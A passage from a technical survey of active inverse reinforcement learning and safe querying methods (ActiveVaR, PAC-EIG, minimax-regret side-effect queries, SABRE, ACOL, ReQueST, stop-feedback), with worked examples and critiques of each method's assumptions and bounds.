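*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) builds its method, ActiveVaR, on value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The value-at-risk of a loss at level α is the smallest z such that the loss is at most z with probability at least α. In the example, going round has a regret of 0 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3, so its value-at-risk is 4 at the 95 per cent level and 0 at the 60 per cent level.

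ActiveVaR works as follows.

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior, take the most probable one, and compute the policy π that is optimal for it.
2. For each state s and each sampled reward R, compute the regret V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s), where V* is the value of the best policy for R.
3. Sort the regrets for each state and read off the value-at-risk, usually at the 95 per cent level.
4. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in the state with the highest value-at-risk, then add the answer to the data.
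5. Stop when the highest value-at-risk over all states is below a threshold ε. Otherwise start again.

Reading off a quantile from a limited number of samples can give too low a figure by luck. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore move further up the sorted list. With N samples, the regret in position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2⌉

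is an upper bound on the value-at-risk with the chosen confidence, where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the learner uses the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. With fewer than 59 samples, no position on the list can give 95 per cent confidence, because all the samples may well fall below the true value-at-risk. The calculation treats the samples as independent. Successive samples from the usual Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods resemble each other, so in practice the learner needs more of them.

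Brown and Niekum also have to fix the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward doubles the regret without changing the best policy. They require the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to one. Their alternative to sampling is a worst-case bound, which puts all the weight on the feature where the learner's behaviour differs most from the demonstrator's. The demonstrations may make that reward extremely unlikely, and the bound is often loose.

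Brown and colleagues compare ActiveVaR with policy entropy on a small grid with four kinds of cell. After one demonstration, both methods chose the same first state. Policy entropy then chose a state beside a blue cell, although every route from that side of the grid had to cross blue, while ActiveVaR chose one beside a yellow cell. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 random features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than policy entropy or random queries.

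Choosing queries by regret has less advantage over choosing them at random when almost every state is informative, because a random query is then rarely wasted. Brown and colleagues also built a grid with a barrier and sparse rewards, where random queries needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

ActiveVaR also takes little computation. In a variant where the demonstrator marks the good and bad parts of a trajectory, it chose a query in 0.01 seconds. ARC, a method based on information gain, learned more from each query but took 866 seconds to choose one. These timings differ by a factor of about 86,000, although Brown and colleagues report a speedup of three orders of magnitude.

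Their driving test is more of an illustration, because there was no true reward to measure regret against. They used a keyboard to drive a simulated car along a three-lane highway, past two slower cars, and ActiveVaR picked the traffic situations where a demonstrated action was most needed. As the number of initial demonstrations grew, it increasingly picked rare situations that the driving had not covered.

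The table-setting experiments measured placement errors. A robot had to learn where to put a vase among four other objects, and where to put a spoon on a table with a bowl and six distractors. After one demonstration, the robot generated 50 random arrangements and queried the one where its placement error had the highest value-at-risk, again at the 95 per cent level. Over 100 trials, these queries led to smaller placement errors than random ones. The value-at-risk stayed above the actual worst error and approached it as demonstrations accumulated. The demonstrations were synthetic, and Brown and colleagues then tried the learned weights on a real robot.

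Value-at-risk can miss rare but severe violations of safety constraints. Suppose the robot's prior had given X only a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden, with Y still at 1/2. After the detour, X would be forbidden with probability 2 per cent. The robot would go through X at an expected cost of 5.98, risking a regret of 96. Because this regret has a probability below 5 per cent, the value-at-risk at the 95 per cent level would be zero, even if the penalty were a million. ActiveVaR would stop without asking, although the question about X would be worth 1.90, more than in the original example. A learner that must avoid rare disasters needs a much higher α and enough samples to estimate such an extreme quantile.

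### Regret that starts further along

Bajgar and colleagues raise the different objection that the regret measured at one state may come from a choice made later. In their example, both actions in state s₀ lead to state s₁. One earns 2 and the other −2, but the learner does not know which is which. In s₁, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and again the learner does not know which. The task ends after either action in s₁.

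With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that guesses wrongly in both states loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from s₀ and 20 from s₁. Bajgar and colleagues give half these amounts because they compare the best policy with the average outcome of guessing, but the two states rank the same way. ActiveVaR therefore asks about s₀, where most of the possible regret comes from the choice in s₁.

If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret before any question is 10.5. An answer about s₀ lowers it to 9.5, and an answer about s₁ lowers it to 1. The problem arises whenever the discount factor is above 0.8. It is smaller if the demonstrator continues from s₀ to the end of the task, since the learner then also sees the action in s₁.

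The remedy is to charge each state only for its own choice. The immediate regret of policy π in state s is

V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)),

the loss from taking the policy's action once and acting optimally afterwards. A wrong guess now costs 4 in s₀ and 20 in s₁, so the learner asks about s₁. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that ActiveVaR could adopt this measure, and they consider it a strong method even without the change.

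### PAC-EIG

PAC-EIG combines immediate regret with expected information gain. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, there must be at least a 90 per cent posterior probability that the policy's regret is no more than 1.

Information about the total amount of regret would be a poor target. Suppose the learner's policy takes a safe action that returns 0, and the two alternatives return 50 and −100 in unknown order. The learner is certain that its regret is 50, so there is nothing to learn about the amount, yet it is certainly making a mistake. Bajgar and colleagues therefore compare the policy's action with each alternative action a separately:

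R(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

In this example, R is 50 for one alternative and 0 for the other, and the learner does not know which is which, so a demonstration can now provide information.

Each comparison gets one of three labels:

- "correct" if R(s, a) = 0;
- "approximately correct" if R(s, a) is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ);
- "not correct" if R(s, a) is ε(1 − γ) or more.

The factor 1 − γ accounts for how small losses add up. A loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step has a discounted total of ε, so with ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the learner's loss at each step must be below 0.1.

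Let E be the full set of labels, one for every state and alternative action. The score of a starting state s₀ is the mutual information between E and the demonstration τ that would follow,

PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D).

The learner estimates this score much as it would estimate Reward-EIG, the information gain about the reward itself, but uses sets of labels in place of reward functions. While it is still learning, its policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, and the convergence proof relies on this choice.

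A question can still give information about regret without reducing it. In the X and Y example, the robot's plan to go round is correct if X is forbidden and incorrect if X is allowed. If we apply the same formula to questions about cells, the answer about X gives 0.918 bits about whether the plan is correct, and the answer about Y gives 0.252 bits because the two cells are correlated. The formula correctly ranks X first, but it gives Y a positive score even though the answer about Y cannot change the route.

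This partial credit can be useful when one answer has value only in combination with another. Suppose a 4-step shortcut crosses two cells, U and V, each independently forbidden with probability 1/2, and the way round again takes 8 steps. Learning that U is allowed would not justify taking the shortcut, since V might still carry a penalty of 100. Each question alone is therefore worth 0, but both together are worth 1, because with probability 1/4 they save 4 steps. A learner that scores questions by this value and looks only one question ahead would never ask, even though either question gives 0.311 bits of information about the label.

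PAC-EIG weights all states equally, even those the learner will rarely visit. The occupancy-weighted variant, νPAC-EIG, multiplies each state's immediate regret by ν(s), the expected discounted number of visits to that state under the learner's policy, before assigning the labels. The sum of these weighted regrets over all states equals the policy's overall regret. Plain PAC-EIG suits a learner that must perform well from any starting state, while νPAC-EIG is better for one that will start in a few known states.

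The weighting made a clear difference on a 10 × 10 grid with random rewards and two possible starts, where each query returned a single action. Over 16 random grids, νPAC-EIG brought the true regret to zero by query 50, and by then the learner also assigned at least 90 per cent probability to its regret being no more than 0.1. ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG had more regret left, and plain PAC-EIG did about as well as those two. ActiveVaR roughly matched the new scores on the 8 × 8 grid, where every cell was equally likely to be the start. The learner needed good actions in almost every state there, so there was less to gain from concentrating on a few.

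### A proof of convergence and the size of its bound

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches the PAC condition after a finite expected number of queries. The proof has three steps.

1. **A bad choice exists somewhere.** If no policy meets the PAC condition, the learner's policy has a regret of at least ε with probability above δ. Whenever its regret is that large, it must lose at least (1 − γ)ε through its choice in some single state. There are |S| states, so at least one of them has such a loss with probability δ/|S| or more.
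2. **A demonstration there is informative.** The policy's action in that state is also the one most likely to be optimal, so it is right with probability at least 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. If it is wrong by (1 − γ)ε, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator prefers some other action to it by a factor of at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε). If it is right, the demonstrator prefers no other action to it. These two predictions differ enough to guarantee a minimum information gain.
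3. **The uncertainty runs out.** The labels have finite entropy at the start, and each query removes at least the minimum on average. Dividing the initial entropy by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of queries.

The minimum gain from step 2 is

EIG_min = δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

For a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, with ε = 1, δ = 0.1, β = 2 and γ = 0.9, the minimum gain is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The proof allows for up to |S||A|(|A| − 1) = 768 labels, because the policy may change during learning. Each label has an entropy of at most ln 3, so the total is at most 844 nats. The bound is therefore 844 / (3 × 10⁻⁸), or roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ queries, which would take a demonstrator about 900 years to answer at one query per second.

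The theorem therefore cannot be used to set a query budget, and Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. A fifth action would make it about six times larger, and halving ε would make it nearly four times larger. Most of the looseness comes from step 2, which assumes that each query gives the learner the least possible information. The theorem does establish that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck in a jail cell, as action entropy does, because some query always offers a positive gain until the PAC condition holds. The same bound covers whole demonstrations, since these include the first action and can only add information.

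### When to stop asking

A learner can use sampled rewards to check the PAC condition without relying on a theorem. It can stop when its policy's regret is at most ε under a share of at least 1 − δ of the samples. This is the same as requiring the value-at-risk of regret at level 1 − δ to be at most ε. ActiveVaR applies the test to the worst state, so it is stricter than a test of average regret over the states where the learner will start.

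The person who sets the threshold must also be able to interpret it, and a regret of 3 units is hard to interpret on its own. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the value of the optimal policy. This removes the effect of scale, but it can still mislead. If the optimal policy has a value of 10 and the learner's policy has a value of 9, the relative regret is 10 per cent. Adding 1 to every reward changes no decision, but with γ = 0.9 it adds 10 to both values and reduces the relative regret to 5 per cent.

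Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using a random policy as the reference point:

normalised regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random).

Normalised regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one no better than random, and it doesn't change if the reward is rescaled or a constant bonus is added. The robot stops asking once the value-at-risk of the normalised regret is at or below the demonstrator's threshold. If a safe default policy already exists, the robot can instead stop when it is confident of improving on the default by a chosen percentage.

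Trinh and colleagues compared their regret rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments. The convergence rule stops when the policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. The validation rule sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy matches all of them. On a grid and a simple driving task, the regret rule almost always stopped at the right time and needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer than the regret rule, but it was significantly less accurate in detecting when the policy was good enough.

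The X and Y example shows why a stable policy is weak evidence that the robot has learned enough. If the demonstrator repeats the same walk three times, the policy doesn't change, so the robot stops under a convergence rule with a patience of three. But the repeated walks don't show whether X is allowed, and the robot's value-at-risk is still 4.

Earlier guarantees based on general concentration inequalities were too loose for a stopping rule. Trinh and colleagues calculated that two of them would require 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations to reach a normalised regret of 0.1 on a set of small grids. Even a regret of 0.5, halfway to a random policy, would require about 65,000 demonstrations under the less demanding of the two. The bound from their own sampling method came close to zero on a 5 × 5 grid within five or six demonstrations.

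Actively choosing demonstrations by the state with the highest value-at-risk reduced the number of states the robot had to ask about by a further 13 per cent, a much smaller gain than active selection brought on grids with sparse rewards.

In a study with 11 people, the regret rule stopped after demonstrations in 22 per cent of states on the grid and 25 per cent in the driving task. The other two rules needed between 45 and 69 per cent. Participants rated the resulting policies somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, perhaps because people chose informative examples while the simulated demonstrator chose states at random.

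None of these rules accounts for the effort of answering the next question. A learner below its regret threshold may still have an easy question worth asking, and one above it may have no question that would help enough. In REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues for assistants based on language models, the assistant estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do after one more answer. It subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question from the second estimate, and asks only if the result is still higher than the first.

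On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than choosing questions by information gain. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often acted without asking, because the correction would provide the same information. Language models played the users in these tests, and another language model estimated the rewards. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss pairs of questions like those about U and V.

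A learner can also decide when to stop without probabilities. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the set of all reward functions consistent with the answers so far and choose the policy whose largest possible regret over that set is smallest. The chosen policy's largest possible regret is called the minimax regret. In the example, going round loses at most 4 and going through X could lose 96, so the robot goes round and the minimax regret is 4.

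The learner asks whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some number, and each answer narrows the range for that reward. It chooses questions that could reduce the minimax regret and can stop once that regret is small enough, often with most of the reward still unknown. Computing minimax regret exactly is slow because it requires solving a mixed-integer program with one integer variable per state-action pair. Minimax regret is also a worst-case measure that gives an implausible reward as much influence as a likely one, so the learner may keep asking long after a Bayesian rule would have stopped.

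### What each guarantee takes for granted

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent guarantee that needs no prior over rewards. The learner chooses among environments with different dynamics, and its worst regret across them falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations. This regret includes an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. The guarantee holds only after a warm-up phase. The length of that phase depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it by hand to a third of the budget. The guarantee covers how fast regret falls but provides no rule for when to stop.

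| Method | What the guarantee covers | Assumption about the reward | Assumption about the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Regret in every state below ε, at posterior level α | Uniform prior over normalised feature weights | Boltzmann-rational, with β set in advance |
| Trinh and colleagues | Normalised regret at most ε, at posterior level α | Prior over weights of features that robot and person share | Boltzmann-rational, with β set in advance |
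| Bajgar and colleagues | PAC condition after a finite expected number of queries | Any prior, but the probabilities refer to its posterior | Boltzmann-rational, with β known |
| Regan and Boutilier | No policy better by more than the minimax regret | True reward within the stated bounds | Correct answers to questions about bounds |
| Villin and colleagues | Worst regret falls roughly as 1/n after the warm-up | Weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights | Optimal for reward plus an entropy bonus of known size |

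A Bayesian guarantee of 95 per cent is an average over the prior. If people's rewards followed the prior, the bound would hold for 95 per cent of them, but it may fail for a person whose wishes are unlikely under the prior. For example, the robot that gave X a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden stopped without asking a question, and would lose 104 if X turned out to be forbidden. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior throughout and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

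Missing features are worse, because more data may not help. If the demonstrator cares about noise and the robot measures only distance, no combination of weights is right. The posterior can still concentrate on the least bad combination, and then the estimated regret will fall while the true regret stays high.

A learner that sets β too high may also stop too soon, because it takes the demonstrator's mistakes as evidence. Trinh and colleagues tested their rule with deliberately bad demonstrations. Its accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until around 30 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the rate of false declarations of success passed 5 per cent when only around 20 per cent were. In their user study, 14 per cent of the grid demonstrations and 8 per cent of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal. Villin and colleagues show that in their setting, a demonstrator who departs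 from the assumed model adds an error that is proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality and that further demonstrations do not remove.

Repeated checking adds a smaller risk. Brown and Niekum's correction provides 95 per cent confidence for one set of posterior samples, but a learner that tests its stopping rule after every answer draws a new set each time. Over many checks, the chance that at least one estimate is too low can rise well above 5 per cent, and the learner stops at the first estimate that passes. Drawing more samples per check takes more computing time but reduces this risk without requiring anything more from the demonstrator.

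## Asking whether a state or a side effect is allowed

The simplest question in the X and Y example was whether X is forbidden. The answer is yes or no, and it applies to every route the robot might plan later. Such questions can also cover things that no demonstration came near, but there are many possible questions. A household robot sent to another room might open doors, push boxes aside, dirty a carpet or frighten the cat, and few people would be willing to answer a question about each. Changes like these are called side effects when the task did not call for them.

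### Changing only what the person has permitted

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the state into features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Each feature is free (the robot may change it), locked (it may not) or unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise.

The best policy under this rule comes from a linear program. Its variables x(s, a) are the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximises

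Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

under two conditions. The visits must be consistent with how the world moves from state to state, and x(s, a) must be zero wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

On its own, the rule can leave the robot with a slow route or none at all. Kim and colleagues found that constraints learned only from demonstrations were also too cautious. Each permission gives the robot more routes to choose from, so it needs to know which permissions are worth asking for.

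In the main example of Zhang and colleagues, a robot must turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet. The others go through an open door, past or around two boxes, and through a second door that is closed. The algorithm first assumes that the robot is free to change every unknown feature, and finds the carpet route. It then locks the carpet, so that the robot may not change it, and solves the problem again. This gives a route that moves the first box and opens the second door. The algorithm keeps locking combinations of the features it has found until it finds no new features.

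Four features are relevant: the carpet, the second door and the two boxes. The house also has a third box and a third door, but the robot never needs to ask about them, because no best route changes them, whatever the answers are. The four relevant features have 16 possible locked subsets, but the algorithm plans a route for only 5 of them. For example, if the best route with the carpet locked doesn't touch the second box, the algorithm doesn't need to plan again with both locked, because the route would be the same.

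### Choosing several questions at once

The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe route and may interrupt the person once, to ask about k features. It chooses them by minimax regret, the worst-case criterion that Regan and Boutilier applied to rewards. For a set of features q,

MR(q) = max_π′ [ V(π′) − V(q, π′) ].

Here π′ is any policy that changes at most k unknown features and is best under some combination of answers. V(q, π′) is the value of the best policy that changes only features in q that π′ also changes. The formula models an adversary who frees exactly the features that π′ changes and locks the rest, so that the robot loses value by not having asked about the freed features. The robot picks the q with the smallest MR.

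Suppose the safe route takes 10 steps. Opening a door shortens it to 6, and opening the door and crossing a rug shortens it to 4. Another route requires moving a box and takes 5 steps. The robot may ask about two of the three objects.

| Ask about | Worst case | Steps with the best choice of questions | Steps with this choice | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and rug | only the box is free | 5 | 10 | 5 |
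| Door and box | door and rug are free, box is locked | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Rug and box | door and rug are free, box is locked | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The robot should ask about the door and the box, although the fastest route needs the door and the rug. A greedy method called Chain of Adversaries would instead use both questions on the door and the rug, because it starts with the policy that would bring the largest improvement. Zhang and colleagues give a case with three carpets in which it fails the same way.

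Checking every possible set of k features takes too long when k is large. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one set, finds the adversary's most damaging policy and adds to a pool the features that this policy changes. It then considers only sets drawn from the pool and stops when the adversary's policies add no new features. It also skips any set that would do no better against a policy it has already found. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither shortcut makes the algorithm miss the best set.

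They tested the algorithm in 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with 10 carpets. MMRQ-k always matched an exhaustive search. Chain of Adversaries did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as k increased. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about 4 carpets and all 10 were relevant. When k was close to the number of relevant carpets, even random questions did well, because the robot could ask about nearly all of them.

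In large houses the robot may have to approximate the search for questions. A poor search leads to less useful questions, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because the linear program still forbids any change without permission.

### Looking for a safe policy, or for proof that there is none

Sometimes every route to the switch changes a feature that the robot isn't sure it may change, so it has no known safe policy to improve on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot starts with a prior probability that each unknown feature is free to change. It asks about one feature at a time, aiming to ask as few questions as possible on average, and stops when it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists.

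Suppose both routes to the switch require opening a door, and then one crosses a rug while the other moves a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the rug and the box are each free with probability 0.6. An obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about its most promising feature, here the rug. This takes 2.24 questions on average.

It is better to begin with the door. If it is locked, no safe route exists and the robot is finished after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about the rug, and asks about the box only if the rug is locked. The expected number of questions is

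1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

The door is a good thing to ask about first because either answer brings the robot closer to a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues keep two lists to measure this progress in larger problems.

The first list contains the set of features each route changes: {door, rug} and {door, box}. Once every set on this list contains a locked feature, the robot has proved that no safe route exists.

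The second list contains the irreducible infeasible sets (IISs), a term from linear programming. An IIS is a set of features for which, when all features outside the set are free, locking the whole set blocks every route but freeing any one of its features opens one. In the example, the IISs are {door} and {rug, box}. A safe route exists if every IIS contains at least one free feature, so here it exists if the door and either the rug or the box are free.

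Each list gives a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to pick as few items as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. An ordinary solver can pick any item, but the robot can pick only the question, and the person's answer determines which list the question helps to cover.

Zhang and colleagues compute the second list as all the sets that share exactly one feature with each route. This formula can miss IISs. Suppose one route needs the door and the rug, another needs the rug and the box, and a third needs the box and the door. No set shares exactly one feature with each route, so the list is empty, although locking any two of the objects would block all three routes. Their program treats an empty list as a sign that a safe policy exists, so it would stop asking immediately. It would not act unsafely, because the linear program it solves at the end would have no solution.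 Computing the list from the definition of an IIS avoids the error.

### Why a greedy choice works

Like most methods, this one chooses each question without planning the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues justify this with adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected gain from a question never rises as other answers come in.

The proof takes one step. The expected number of IISs that a question about a feature will cover is the probability that the feature is free times the number of uncovered IISs that contain it. Answers can only shrink this number. The same argument applies to the other list, with the probability that the feature is locked in place of the probability that it is free.

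Golovin and Krause showed in 2011 that under this property, always choosing the option with the largest expected gain is close to optimal. A question that the robot passes over now cannot become more valuable later, so looking only one step ahead loses little. The questions about U and V lack this property when the robot scores them by the regret they prevent, because the answer to one can make the other valuable. Counting covered sets instead credits each question for its own contribution.

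The guarantee applies to one list at a time, and the robot does not know in advance which of the two it will manage to cover. Zhang and colleagues' set-cover score therefore adds the expected progress on both:

score = P(free) × share of uncovered IISs containing the feature + P(locked) × share of uncovered routes containing it.

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug and the box score 0.5 each, so the robot correctly starts with the door.

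The score can favour the wrong question when one outcome is much more likely. Suppose the door is free with probability 0.9, and the rug and the box with probability 0.1 each. The door still scores highest, 0.55 against 0.5. But a safe route exists with probability only 0.17, so the robot should try to prove that there is none, and the quickest way is to find that the rug and the box are both locked. A second rule, the inverse-coverage-ratio rule, estimates how many more questions each outcome would require and weights the estimates by the outcomes' probabilities. It picks the rug first.

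| Chance that door, rug and box are free | Rule | First question | Expected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | Most likely route | Rug or box | 2.24 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | Set-cover score | Door | 1.70 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | Set-cover score | Door | 2.71 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | Inverse coverage ratio | Rug or box | 2.09 |

Choosing the question with the highest expected information gain about whether a safe route exists would also give the correct choice in both cases. In the first case, asking about the door yields 0.66 bits and asking about the rug 0.03. In the second, the door yields 0.03 bits and the rug 0.22. The 2020 experiments did not include this baseline. The closest baselines chose the question whose answer was most likely to leave a high probability that a safe route exists, or a high probability that none does.

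Those experiments used random 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets. Both new rules asked nearly as few questions as the exact optimum, with the inverse-coverage-ratio rule slightly closer. The exact optimum took 41 seconds per question to compute with 14 carpets. One of the probability-based baselines was competitive when the carpets' chances of being free were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but did much worse in some narrower ranges. In a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, the exact optimum was infeasible to compute, and the inverse-coverage-ratio rule again came closest to the best possible number of questions.

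### Asking only where the candidate rules disagree

A list of doors and carpets is enough for a small house, but a robot that sees its surroundings through a camera would need a rule that also covers states it has never met. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, a method for learning such a rule without taking an unsafe action. Between training episodes, the robot may ask an oracle whether an action is safe in a state it has already visited. For example, a robot that has reached the top of a staircase can ask whether moving forward is safe without trying it first.

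SABRE starts with a class of candidate rules, each of which labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe. Each answer eliminates the candidates that contradict it. The region of disagreement is the set of states where the remaining candidates label at least one action differently. The method then repeats three steps.

1. **Find the policies that are certainly safe.** These are the policies that every remaining candidate allows, plus one policy known to be safe from the start, such as not moving.
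2. **Explore towards uncertainty.** Using only these policies, the robot learns to reach the region of disagreement as often as possible. In this phase it ignores the reward for the task.
3. **Ask.** After a batch of episodes, the robot asks about the actions on which the candidates disagree in the states it visited. It asks nothing about the others, because the remaining candidates already settle them.

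At the end, the robot optimises the task's reward using only policies that are certainly safe. A simpler robot would pursue the reward from the start and ask whenever it met an uncertain state. Bennett and colleagues could not bound the number of questions this robot would ask, because it does not act to shrink the region of disagreement.

Under SABRE's assumptions, the robot is guaranteed never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, and its final policy is close to the best safe policy with high probability. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss in return, while the number of questions grows with log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many questions.

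The certainty depends on the true safety rule being among the candidates and on the robot starting with a safe policy. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. The theory also assumes that the oracle's answers are correct.

Their experiment is a small proof of concept in which these conditions hold. In 7,000 five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and reached about the same return as a standard algorithm that took many. It queried roughly 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is about 70 questions if the figure counts only the actions the robot took and about 280 if it counts all four actions available in each state.

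### Learning only the part of the boundary that matters

SABRE tries to settle every disagreement that a safe policy could run into, but a learner that only has to choose the best permitted option can ignore many of them. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. The learner has a fixed list of options, such as controllers for a car, and knows the reward of each one. An option is permitted if a weighted sum of its features is at or below zero, but the learner doesn't know the weights. Each query returns this sum for one option, with random error.

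The learner uses the answers to compute an interval for each option that contains the option's true sum with high probability. The table gives an example with four controllers.

| Controller | Reward | Interval for the sum | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | forbidden |
| B | 8 | −0.2 to 0.3 | unknown, and could be the best choice |
| C | 7 | −0.6 to −0.1 | permitted |
| D | 5 | −0.4 to 0.4 | unknown, but worse than C |

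Only B matters now. The learner is even less sure about D, but it would never choose D over C. The method, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), queries to resolve options like B and stops when none are left. It may query a different option if the answer would narrow B's interval, since the same weights apply to all the options.

An option close to the boundary takes many queries to classify. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of features and with one over the squared distance to the boundary, so halving the distance requires four times as many. Lindner and colleagues also tested problems with extra features that had no bearing on the best choice. Adding more of these features did not increase the number of queries ACOL needed, but it did for methods that tried to reduce uncertainty everywhere.

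ACOL may query forbidden options while it is learning. This is acceptable for a controller in a simulator but not for a robot near a staircase. A version that avoided violations by querying only options already known to be permitted needed far more queries in a test with ten options on a line, and it got stuck in all the other test problems.

In a driving simulation, ACOL needed around 100,000 yes-or-no answers to find the right controller with its theoretical guarantee. At five seconds per answer, this would take a person about 139 hours. Replacing the theoretical intervals with much narrower ones, chosen by trial, reduced the number to around 1,000 answers, or about 83 minutes. In the tests, the narrower intervals always led to the correct controller if they were above a certain width, but this isn't guaranteed for a new problem.

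The same simulation shows why a learner might ask about constraints instead of learning a penalty. Lindner and colleagues changed the car's goal in one test and blocked the road in another. The same constraint worked in both tests, but the penalty needed a different weight in each. Even with the smallest penalty that kept it within the rules, the car earned less reward than it did with the constraint.

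### Asking about behaviour that never happened

SABRE can ask only about states it has visited, so a danger that it never comes near remains unknown. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the learner make up the behaviour it asks about. In their method, ReQueST, the learner first trains a model of how the world looks and moves. It uses this model to generate short trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The learner generates four kinds of trajectory:

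- ones on which the networks disagree most;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- ones that differ most from everything the person has labelled so far.

A further term in the score favours realistic trajectories, because a person cannot label a meaningless image.

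In a navigation test, the learner trained in the corner of a map opposite a trap, then started beside the trap when tested. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The two baselines, whose queries covered only behaviour that occurred in training, learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

Reddy and colleagues designed the test so that a learner confined to its training environment would hardly ever see the trap. When they measured performance in the training corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. They also gave the learner a model of how the agent moves and used a simulated user to supply the labels.

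Normally, the learner has to build its model of the world from real experience, and it may enter unsafe states while collecting that experience. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing one model for many tasks, or training it on safe demonstrations. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) followed up by testing ReQueST with human feedback in simulated 3D environments, where it reduced unsafe behaviour by an order of magnitude compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The people involved still had to be able to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states.

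### Interruptions the learner did not ask for

All these methods leave it to the learner to decide what to ask. With stop-feedback, the person watches the learner and interrupts when something looks dangerous. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of an interruption as

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ_t γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)]),

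where c is the unknown danger of each step, and α and γ describe how cautious the person is. The sum covers the steps the person expects the learner to take next. With α = 1 and a single danger of size 1 five steps ahead, a person with γ = 0.8 stops the learner with probability 0.28, and one with γ = 0.98 with probability 0.60. The learner applies Bayes' rule to infer c from the moments when the person interrupted and from the runs when the person did not.

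When a person stops a robot, it learns that something ahead is dangerous but not which thing. Suppose the robot in the X and Y example sets off along the direct route, and the person stops it one step before X and two steps before Y. Under the model with α = 1, γ = 0.8 and a danger of 1 for each forbidden cell, the stop raises the probability that X is forbidden only from 67 to 74 per cent, whereas asking about X directly would have settled the question.

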